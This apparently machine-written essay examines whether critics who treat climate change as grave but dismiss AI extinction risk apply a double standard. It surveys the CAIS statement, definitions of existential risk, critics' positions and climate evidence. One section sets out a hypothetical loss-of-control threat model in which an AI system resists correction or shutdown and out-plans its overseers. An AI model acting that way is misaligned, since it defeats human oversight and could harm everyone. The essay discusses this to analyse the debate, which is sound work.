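# Climate-concerned critics who dismiss AI extinction risk

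## What does it mean to call AI an extinction risk, and where does climate change come in?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies. They named pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those dangers, but not climate change.

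More than 350 people signed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the methods behind modern AI, headed the list. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership did. People who work on global warming signed too, including Alan Robock, a professor of climate science at Rutgers University, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

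The signatories' one-sentence statement gave no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) ties the danger to "advanced, future AI systems", so the warning was not about the chatbots of 2023.

The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the statement left out catastrophic climate change, although it had "very likely already begun". In its press release, CAIS gave no reason for its choice of examples. Supporters of the statement guessed at one in the comments under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on a forum where many people who worry about AI write. One was surprised at the omission. Another thought it tactically correct, because many people "would not be willing to put AI X-Risk on par with climate". Others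 worried that the comparison would bring in party politics, or that warming is too gradual to make a good analogy. These guesses are weak evidence of CAIS's actual reasons.

The guess about public reaction was reasonable, though. In a US survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of people agreed with the CAIS sentence and 26% disagreed. The group then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "alongside", which can be read as "as important as" or as "somewhere on the same list".

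Other lists of grave dangers include both AI and climate change. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The resulting report, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covers AI and climate change along with nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroid or comet impacts. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* lists five risks, including climate change and the use of AI in military decisions.

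### Extinction, existential, catastrophic

Extinction risk is the chance that something kills every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that if even a small population survives, extinction has not happened. Existential risk is a wider class that includes extinction and any collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives one reason to keep the terms apart in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature.

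"Catastrophic" is a looser term, and writers on AI define it very differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves it for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. A famine that killed five million people would meet the second definition but might well not meet the first.

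In practice, people often fail to distinguish these terms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found examples on both sides. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves in her book from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without distinguishing them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Bengio also appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms in a 2023 article on AI and catastrophic risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does not define existential risk in a paper whose title asks whether power-seeking AI is one. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so the criticism was partly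 of his own side.

The term "existential risk" was ambiguous before the CAIS statement. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who later argued against the statement, had already described two competing definitions in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The term can mean a risk that threatens to end the species, or one that threatens a drastic and lasting fall in the quality of life. Politicians are no more careful when they talk about climate change. The *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* notes that Joe Biden and Kamala Harris have both called it an existential threat, and it is hard to know whether either meant that it could kill everyone.

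Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge the wider sense of "existential risk", but propose that the term should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because extinction dominates the present debate. Their definition is tidier, but the wider sense is worth keeping because theirs would draw attention away from two outcomes that matter a great deal in any comparison with climate change. Extreme heat could cause societies to break down permanently, and people could survive but live under AI systems they can no longer overrule.

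### How warming and AI could do harm

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. As the average temperature rises, heatwaves kill more people, droughts and floods ruin more harvests, and the sea rises over low coasts. Most of this follows from physics, but the worst outcomes depend on events that are much harder to model. Harvests might fail in several regions in the same year, which would raise food prices and force people to move, and governments might fall or go to war. Warming can also cause more warming, for instance when thawing ground releases greenhouse gas. Participants in a 1988 conference in Toronto ranked climate risks second only to global nuclear war. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Luke Kemp cites that ranking alongside an estimate that a full-scale nuclear war could kill more than five billion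 people, and asks whether warming could ever be as bad.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction from AI. One is misuse, which includes accidents and doesn't require a machine with aims of its own. A state, a group or a lone attacker could use AI to build a weapon otherwise out of reach. Language models can pass on expert knowledge about dangerous pathogens, and gene synthesis keeps getting cheaper, so more people could attempt such an attack. To show how easily a useful system can be repurposed, they cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers had AI software for designing medicines generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, and even a weapon that killed millions would fall far short of causing extinction.

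The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and nobody can stop them. The argument has several steps:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then his food did.
- Almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and prevents changes to the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence.
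- A system able to improve its own intelligence might do so over and over, each round making the next one easier. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965.
- People notice that the system is not doing what they meant, and they try to correct it or switch it off. Correction would defeat the system's goal, so the system works against it.
- If the system by then plans and persuades far better than any human, the attempt fails.

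Unlike misuse, this route assumes AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. Lazar and colleagues took "risk of extinction from AI" in the CAIS sentence to refer to this route, in which an autonomous agent goes rogue. Warming has no parallel to the step about correction, because the atmosphere may respond slowly to efforts to cool it but does not plan around them.

Another view of AI risk makes it look much more like climate change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* rejects the comparison with a sudden nuclear strike in favor of nuclear winter, the slow failure of connected systems after the bombs have fallen. On this view, AI disrupts things societies depend on, such as a shared sense of what is true, and the effects cascade. Such harm could become severe without an AI takeover, but it is much harder to argue that it could kill every human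 being.

### Four levels of harm

Both risks come in degrees, and most of the confusion in this debate clears up once the degrees are side by side.

| Level | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | Heat deaths, floods and crop losses that researchers have already measured | Wrongful arrests, biased decisions, breaches of privacy, labour exploitation |
| Central forecast | More than 2 °C of warming this century under current policies, with widespread damage and no end to civilisation | More capable systems in wide use, with lost jobs, more misinformation and more surveillance |
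| Catastrophe | Very high warming, or the collapse of societies | An engineered pandemic with a vast death toll, or a loss of control that leaves survivors |
| Extinction | Every human dies, probably through knock-on effects of warming such as war or famine | Every human dies, through misuse or loss of control |

The top row is the firmest for both. The AI Incident Database, a public register, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that researchers often treat such harms as marginal to "AI safety" and reserve that term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this is a mistake and that one field should cover both.

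The weakest cell is the central forecast for AI. Climate scientists run shared models on shared emissions scenarios to produce a middle estimate. AI forecasters have no comparable common model, and they disagree about the next ten years, let alone the next eighty. (Hassabis said in 2023 that the world needed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.) The catastrophe row also combines disasters that would pass with others, such as a permanent loss of control, that would count as existential even if people survived.

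Many arguments in this dispute compare one level of climate risk with a different level of AI risk. When Lazar and colleagues ask whether AI extinction is as pressing as a climate catastrophe that has already begun, they compare extinction from AI with climate harm short of extinction. Survey answers collected by Rethink Priorities include both matched and mismatched comparisons. One respondent wrote that environmental change "will make us extinct way way sooner" than AI, which compares extinction with extinction, though the claim is doubtful. Another pointed to bad air and an earth "literally being on fire", which compares a present harm with a hypothetical one. People who fear AI can also use mismatched levels to argue the opposite, by comparing the death of everyone with economists' middle estimates of what warming will cost.

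Such a comparison can be reasonable for somebody deciding where to spend money this year, who may weigh a harm in progress against one that might never arrive. David Krueger (2026), by contrast, has a reason to look only at the bottom row, because he argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. But it is a mistake to draw conclusions about evidence from a mismatched comparison. Measured heat deaths show that warming kills people, but they do not show that climate extinction is better supported than AI extinction, just as a wrongful arrest does not show that AI will take over the world.

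### Four positions

A person can take the risks from AI and climate change seriously at the same time, as Daniel Holz does. He chairs the committee that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to disaster. Climate change is one of the committee's standing concerns. When the interviewer Liron Shapira pressed him in *Doomsday Clock*, Holz said that AI systems with the wrong goals are "definitely one of the reasons" his committee calls AI a growing concern.

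The careers charity 80,000 Hours comes close to worrying only about AI, at least as an extinction risk. It ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, but a commenter on the forum post *Climate change problem profile* quotes its guess that warming's indirect contribution to other existential risks is something like 1 in 1,000. That guess concerns the bottom row of the table, so the charity could still think warming will do enormous damage. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a fair example of someone who worries about neither. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 lists existential risk and sustainability among the ideas he considers enemies of progress.

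The remaining group treats climate change as a grave danger and AI extinction as speculation, distraction or marketing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the CAIS statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and listed "climate collapse" among the things AI is making worse today. Lazar and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They grant that recent progress may have raised the chance of a rogue AI, and deny only that preventing it is a global priority. This report examines whether people who hold this climate-only position ask for the same kind and amount of evidence for both risks. Asking for more evidence of the AI risk is a double standard only if no relevant difference between the risks justifies it.

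## Who are the critics, and what do they claim?

Critics close to the climate-only position hold different views on extinction risk. Some think the idea of extinction by AI makes no sense. Others think it is possible but very unlikely, say that nobody has shown it to be a danger, or accept the danger but put other problems first. Most also say that talking about extinction is itself harmful. Their climate concerns differ too. Some are concerned about how dangerous warming is, while others have a narrower concern, mainly about the energy AI uses.

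### From stochastic parrots to a "fantasy"

In 2021 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues. They objected to the race for ever larger language models, partly because training them takes a lot of energy and harms the environment. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, should bear that harm for models that mostly serve English speakers.

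They also doubted that the models understood anything. Bender explained why in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast episode from autumn 2025. Fluent speakers meet a word's spelling and meaning together, so they rarely notice that the two are separate. A language model captures only which pieces of words occur together in a large body of text. By repeatedly picking a likely next word, it produces text that looks like something a person might have written, although nobody meant anything by it. The name "stochastic parrots" reflects this, since parrots imitate speech and "stochastic" means randomly determined. At the time, Bender worried that readers would come across such text without knowing where it came from; she was not discussing extinction.

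*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in February 2024, calls the idea of rogue machines destroying humanity a "fantasy". Bender wrote the essay with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). It compares language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase, and disputes the other side's evidence. Microsoft researchers had claimed to find intelligence in the output of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and OpenAI had claimed that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. Bender and Hanna replied that outsiders could not test this because OpenAI would not describe the data. That is a fair complaint about those reports, but it doesn't show that the systems lacked the ability.

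Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will take over and wipe out humanity. Hanna told KQED that this was "the wrong question". Bender said that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, it is unclear which technologies a p(doom) estimate is about.

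Bender and Hanna's claim that language models understand nothing is the most sweeping of any critic's here, but it covers less than it seems to. It is hard to see how a model with no grasp of the world could scheme against people, so the argument bears on loss of control. It is a much weaker answer to concerns about misuse. Bender and Hanna themselves hold that systems without understanding already do grave harm, and Hanna gave weapons targeting in Gaza as an example. Such a system could presumably also help somebody make a pathogen. Their case also concerns current text generators, and calling a future system a fantasy is not an argument that nobody can build it.

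### "Extremely unlikely"

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, says that current models arguably have some understanding of the world. It also assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at almost any cognitive task, will one day exist. Even then, it judges extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", though "not an impossibility", because such a system would run into physical limits and people would have many chances to step in.

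In an essay about AI, one group of critics called accelerating climate change a civilisational risk, "perhaps even existential". This makes them the clearest case of critics who rank climate above AI as an existential risk. They did not explain how warming could lead to extinction. That is understandable, since climate was a side issue in the essay, but it leaves unclear what evidence persuaded them.

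Richards and colleagues made a narrower claim than their title suggests, denying only that AI extinction should be a global priority on the level of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They wanted some of the research to continue, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour that AI systems develop without an engineer intending it. They also complained that many in AI ethics dismiss progress in AI altogether, which describes Bender and Hanna fairly well.

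They attached no number to "extremely unlikely", which weakens their claim. The phrase could describe a chance of one in a million or one in two hundred, and those would justify very different policies.

One of the four authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. People who distrust extinction warnings because AI executives sign them should be equally suspicious of a reassurance signed by one. But who signed an argument doesn't settle whether it is right.

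### "Very hypothetical"

Sasha Luccioni has some of the strongest climate credentials among the AI researchers in this debate. In 2023 she was climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and according to Turing Post she is a founding member of Climate Change AI. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, from the week of the CAIS statement, she said it was misleading to put AI extinction on the same level as climate change and pandemics. She called those two "very concrete, current risks" affecting millions of people, and the destruction of humanity by AI "very hypothetical".

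Luccioni brought climate change into the comparison herself, since the CAIS signatories had not mentioned it. The comparison is also mismatched, because it sets present harm from warming against extinction by AI. But she is plainly right about which problem is hurting people now.

Later that year, in a TED talk called *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, Luccioni described an email from a stranger who told her that her work would end humanity. She said that nobody really knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years, but that a focus on future existential risks is "a distraction" from what AI is already doing, such as emitting carbon, using artists' work without consent and contributing to wrongful arrests. The blurb posted with the talk in November 2023 begins "AI won't kill us all", which is a firmer claim than any she made on stage.

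Her uncertainty is a good reason to call the risk unproven. It is a poor reason to call it small, since somebody who can't foresee the next twenty years can't rule out very bad ones. (It is an equally poor reason for confidence that doom is coming.)

Others had made similar arguments before the CAIS statement. On 15 May 2023, the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* responded to Hinton's first public warnings and to that March's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In it, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the institute, told readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that computing now accounts for more emissions than aviation, and that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today. The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published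 in June 2023, shares their doubt but is more hopeful about the technology. It treats superintelligent AI as even more speculative than human-level AI, but says that today's narrower systems could help with climate change, which it lists among the century's most pressing challenges.

Calling AI extinction risk science fiction is a weak argument against it. People have met the scenario in fiction before, but films have also featured pandemics and nuclear war, which are real risks.

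### Accepting the risk and putting other problems first

Lazar and colleagues reach a similar ranking without denying the danger. They argue partly from the signatories' behaviour. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Most of them presumably don't believe this, so they must think that runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate. If so, Lazar and colleagues say, harms that people can reduce now should come first.

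They add that whatever a rogue AI could do, a "rogue human" with help from AI could probably do much earlier. This argument shifts attention from loss of control to misuse, but it still allows for catastrophe. They also endorse the precautionary principle and want extreme risks to be part of the conversation about AI without dominating it. They think people may have more collective control over the future of AI than over climate change, so they would ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants superintelligent systems at all.

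The inference from behaviour is weak, because an executive could sincerely fear the technology and carry on because rivals would build it anyway. The argument about urgency is better, but it becomes weaker if the unforeseen advance comes soon, or if the preparations take so long that they must start well before the danger is visible.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) open *AI and the falling sky*, a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, with a Buddhist tale in which a falling fruit convinces a hare that the earth is ending and the other animals stampede after it. But they propose taking existential risk "seriously alongside other urgent ethics concerns", a milder conclusion than their title suggests. Using a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, they argue that a safety culture in AI companies, safety features built in early and preparation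 for crises would each reduce the risk.

They object that forecasters of AI catastrophe cannot draw on empirical evidence. In support, they quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of AI extinction, who wrote that there are no actuarial statistics for it as there are for asteroid strikes. Yudkowsky and his critics therefore agree that the statistics are missing but disagree about what follows from that.

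In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker, the bioethicist who led the group, listed climate change as an existential risk, together with nuclear weapons and emerging infectious diseases. She said that these could "wipe out large numbers of people". Her group's paper uses "existential risk" in the wider sense, which includes drastic and permanent damage as well as extinction, but large numbers of deaths alone would not meet that definition. Her wording is therefore looser than the paper's, though a remark to a university press office is weak evidence of her considered view.

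Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) took a harder line outside the paper. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, an April blog post, they wrote that the remedy for bias and labour exploitation is not "to direct our gaze to the distant future". They would start with the power of the large technology companies. They returned to the theme in September in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*.

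### Objections to the discussion itself

Some of the critics' claims are about the effects of talking about extinction risk, and don't depend on an estimate of how likely extinction is. The most prominent example is a June 2023 editorial in the science journal Nature, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", unlike serious discussion of "actual risks". The editors also compared talk of existential risk to a magician's sleight of hand, and said that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies that the more disastrous a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take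 it seriously.

The editorial is about AI, and it matters here because the journal influences science policy. It also makes two claims without separating them. The first is that extinction talk is unconstructive, which is a claim about public debate. The second, implied by the contrast with "actual risks", is that the danger isn't real, and that would need a different kind of support.

Most of the climate-concerned critics argue in some form that talk of extinction risk distracts public debate from known harms. Bender told Vice that the CAIS statement looked like "a media stunt", and Luccioni said that it let companies such as OpenAI control the narrative and draw attention away from consent, copyright and false information. Richards and colleagues think that attention is finite and that giving priority to existential risk may make known harms harder to reduce, whereas work on known harms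 does not weaken defences against extinction.

### The objection to longtermism

Another complaint is about longtermism, the moral view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Jecker and colleagues set out the case for it before they attack it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people alive today are a tiny minority of everyone who might ever live, so it is parochial to risk the whole future for an advantage limited to the present. William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and then consider what they would want people to do today. On either argument, extinction is worse than almost any other disaster because it would also prevent all the lives still to come.

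Émile P. Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, has called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" (quoted in Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*).

Torres and Gebru directed the objection at a wider group of ideologies. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, they coined that acronym in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to humanity transcending its present limits. Effective altruism aims to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence, and the rationalists are a loose community devoted to better reasoning. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres traced the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad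 as a person's, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that racist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote that the people who promote AI and the people who fear it have "common origins" in these ideologies.

A history of this kind can show whose interests a research agenda serves, but the agenda's factual claims may be correct even if its ideas have ugly origins.

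Jecker and colleagues make the more direct moral case. They say the movement claims to speak for all humanity, yet a 2022 article in Time described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties, with a degree, in North America or Europe. They report that MacAskill himself concedes longtermism would direct resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone following this logic would buy anti-malarial nets when there is "a robot apocalypse to halt". They also argue that if AI wiped out humanity, the people who never came to exist as a result would not have been wronged.

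That last argument is quite plausible, but it leaves out people alive today. Extinction within the next few decades would kill about eight billion of them, which is reason enough to fear it without any theory about the far future. Jecker and colleagues say that longtermism doesn't logically require anyone to accept claims of existential risk. Someone can also reject longtermism and still sign the CAIS statement.

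The objection is also awkward for anyone who cares about climate change, because much of the case for cutting emissions concerns people not yet born. The critics' reply draws on Jecker and colleagues' response to MacAskill, who likens longtermists to abolitionists and feminists. Jecker and colleagues argue that those campaigners fought injustices of their own time and helped the next generation by doing so. Climate campaigners fit that description well, since warming already hurts people and will hurt their children more. This is a real difference between the two causes, but it is smaller the sooner one expects dangerous AI.

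None of this is a denial that AI could kill everyone. Torres opposes the CAIS statement and longtermism, but a person can reject both and still fear AGI. According to the summary of their paper in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with undefined uses. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible. In practice, this is close to what people ask for when they want to halt AGI for fear of extinction. The TESCREAL argument is compatible with a high or low probability of extinction, so it gives no reason to list Torres among those who think extinction is impossible.

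### Klein, and people who dismiss extinction for other reasons

Naomi Klein, a professor of climate justice at the University of British Columbia, is the best-known climate writer among AI's critics. Romero (2023) reports in *AI's Greatest Lie* that in May 2023 Klein took "hallucination", engineers' term for a chatbot's inventions, and used it against the executives promoting AI. This was some weeks before the CAIS statement.

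Her fullest recent statement is an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Klein (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, argues that a race between companies and countries for ever more computing power is incompatible with climate goals. She says societies can either leave fossil fuels in time to avoid perhaps two degrees of warming or cover the world in data centres "in order to summon a digital god". She sees a place for smaller systems trained on carefully chosen data, for instance in medical research or the efficient use of renewable energy. Her scorn for the digital god suggests that she doesn't expect one to arrive, but she doesn't say in the interview whether AI could cause extinction, so counting her as denying the risk would be a guess.

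Other people talk about AI extinction in much the same words but have quite different concerns. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Castro (2025) says that calls for a ban rest on "speculation, not evidence". He opposes a ban for the sake of scientific progress, economic strength and national security, and mentions climate research as something AI is speeding up. Andreessen, who worries about neither AI extinction nor climate change, is further still from the critics in this section.

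By contrast, *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, places warnings about AI alongside Bertrand Russell's odds of three to one against humanity surviving the century and Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s. It concludes that people are terrible at foreseeing apocalypses, including ecological ones. That may be too hard on both kinds of warning, but it at least treats them alike.

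### The positions side by side

| Critic | View of climate | View of AI extinction | Strength of claim | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | Object to the environmental costs of AI | A "fantasy"; p(doom) is the wrong question | Incoherent; harmful to discuss | 2023–2025 |
| Richards and colleagues | A civilisational risk, perhaps existential | Possible in principle, "extremely unlikely" | Very unlikely; harmful to discuss as a priority | 2023 |
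| Luccioni | A concrete risk affecting millions now | "Very hypothetical"; nobody knows the next 20 years | Unproven; harmful to discuss | 2023 |
| Mittelstadt and Wachter | Concerned about emissions from computing | An imagined, long-term risk | Unproven; harmful to discuss | May 2023 |
| Lazar and colleagues | Catastrophic change has very likely begun | Possible, after an advance nobody can predict | Real but less urgent | May 2023 |
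| Jecker and colleagues | An existential risk | Odds unknown; take it seriously with other concerns | Real but less urgent; harmful when it dominates | 2024 |
| Gebru and Torres | Gebru objected in 2021 to the climate cost of large models | Oppose building AGI; the argument needs no estimate of the risk | Harmful ideology; no denial | 2021–2024 |
| Klein | Her central concern; AI's expansion is incompatible with climate goals | No claim about extinction | None | February 2026 |

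The fourth column matters most for judging replies to the critics, because an answer to one claim often doesn't address the next. If a laboratory proved that an AI system can form long-term plans and resist attempts to switch it off, the result would seriously undermine the claim that rogue AI is a fantasy. But Richards and colleagues would not need to change their minds, since they already assume a superintelligent system and doubt only that it could cause human extinction.

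If careful forecasters agreed on a 1% chance of extinction from AI this century, most people would stop calling it extremely unlikely, and Luccioni would have to stop calling the risk very hypothetical. Lazar and colleagues could still say that the danger is decades away and that wrongful arrests are happening now. If the same forecasters put most of the danger in the next five years, that argument would fail too. Even then, someone could argue that true warnings do damage, because frightening the public is a poor way to get good laws.

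Proof that discussing AI extinction risk takes nothing away from climate policy would refute the critics' charge that it is a distraction, but it would not show that extinction is any more likely.

Both sides exploit the differences between these claims. A critic who is challenged can retreat from calling extinction risk a "fantasy" to calling it a "distraction" without admitting the change. People who fear extinction can refute the claim that it is impossible, then write as if they had shown that the risk deserves the same priority as nuclear war.

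## Is the evidence for AI extinction weaker than the evidence for climate catastrophe?

The evidence about climate change gets weaker as the outcomes get worse. It is overwhelming for the warming so far and good for the middle forecasts, but there is much less evidence on whether societies would collapse, and almost none on human extinction. Whether the evidence for AI extinction is weaker therefore depends on the level of climate harm it is compared with, and the critics have a much stronger case at some levels than at others.

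### Warming so far, and the middle forecasts

Physicists worked out in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, long before anyone could measure the resulting warming. Measurements now agree with the theory. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that the world warmed by about 1.1 °C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and called human influence on that warming unequivocal. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, a pattern that extra greenhouse gas would produce but a brighter sun would not.

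Climate modellers have also checked their predictions against what happened later. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for errors such as misjudging how much greenhouse gas people would emit.

Climate experts agree that people are causing global warming, but they don't agree on how bad it will get. A 2021 review led by the writer Mark Lynas found that fewer than 1 in 100 peer-reviewed climate papers disputed the human cause.

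The main physical uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the IPCC's best estimate as 3 °C and its "likely" range, meaning at least a 66% chance, as 2.5 to 4 °C. It also gives an 18% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C. That looks high, because at most 34% of the probability lies outside the likely range, and more than half of that would have to be above 4.5 °C. Still, the uncertainty is skewed towards greater warming, since nobody has ruled out a value above 4.5 °C, whereas the IPCC has essentially ruled out one below 1.5 °C.

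How much the world warms also depends on how much people emit. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the trajectory of the early 2020s leads to 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. If governments kept all their long-term pledges, the central estimate would be 2.1 °C.

AI forecasters have no such record, and no agreed quantity, like carbon dioxide concentration, from which to calculate future harm. For the middle forecasts, the critics are right that the evidence for climate change is far stronger, and the difference is large enough to justify treating the two risks differently.

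### How bad could warming get?

In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and his co-authors ask whether warming could cause worldwide collapse or even human extinction, a subject they call "dangerously underexplored". They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They define an "extinction threat" as anything that contributes plausibly and significantly to the total risk of extinction, though they admit that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous.

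Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern. Changes in climate played some part in the collapse of earlier societies and in each of the five great mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain many systems at once until they failed together, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. And it could leave people unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

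Some of the supporting figures are alarming. In the main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. If emissions and population both grow fairly fast, by about 2070 around two billion people would live where the annual average temperature exceeds 29 °C. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

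These harms fall far short of extinction. Losing a tenth of the maize would raise prices and cause hunger. Extreme heat would kill many people and make others move, but 30 million people already live with it. To cause extinction, hunger and migration would have to bring down governments, the disorder would have to spread, and something would then have to kill the survivors. Kemp and colleagues describe the earlier parts of this cascade quite well, but nobody has measured the later ones. They also cite a simulation in which a type of low cloud breaks up at high concentrations of carbon dioxide and adds about 8 °C of warming. They call such effects "largely speculative", and the critics often use the word "speculative" about AI too.

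*Climate Endgame* is mostly a request for research, and it contains no probability of extinction. Kemp and his co-authors wanted studies of extreme climate states, mass death and illness, and how fragile societies are. They also wanted a single assessment of catastrophe that combined the results with other global dangers. They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, since none of its 14 special reports had covered it.

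The IPCC has said little about the worst cases. In its sixth assessment, it identified 15 tipping elements, parts of the climate system such as ice sheets that could change abruptly or irreversibly once warming passes some threshold. It also found that heat and humidity could expose between half and three-quarters of humanity to life-threatening conditions by the end of the century. But it had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to assess, and it has not concluded that warming will bring down civilisation or kill everyone. People who say that science predicts human extinction from climate change are going well beyond the IPCC's findings.

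Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) responded to the request for more research in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that worst cases deserve study but denied that researchers neglect them. By their count, roughly half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts concern the most extreme emissions pathways, which they say experts now widely consider implausible. They also rejected the pathway behind the figure of two billion people, because it assumes the world in 2100 will rely heavily on coal and have no climate policy. On a high-emissions pathway they find more believable, warming would very likely fall between 2.1 and 3.5 °C, and the projected damage would be about 2 to 15% of world output in 2100. Even with pessimistic economic assumptions, income per person would more than double in most countries.

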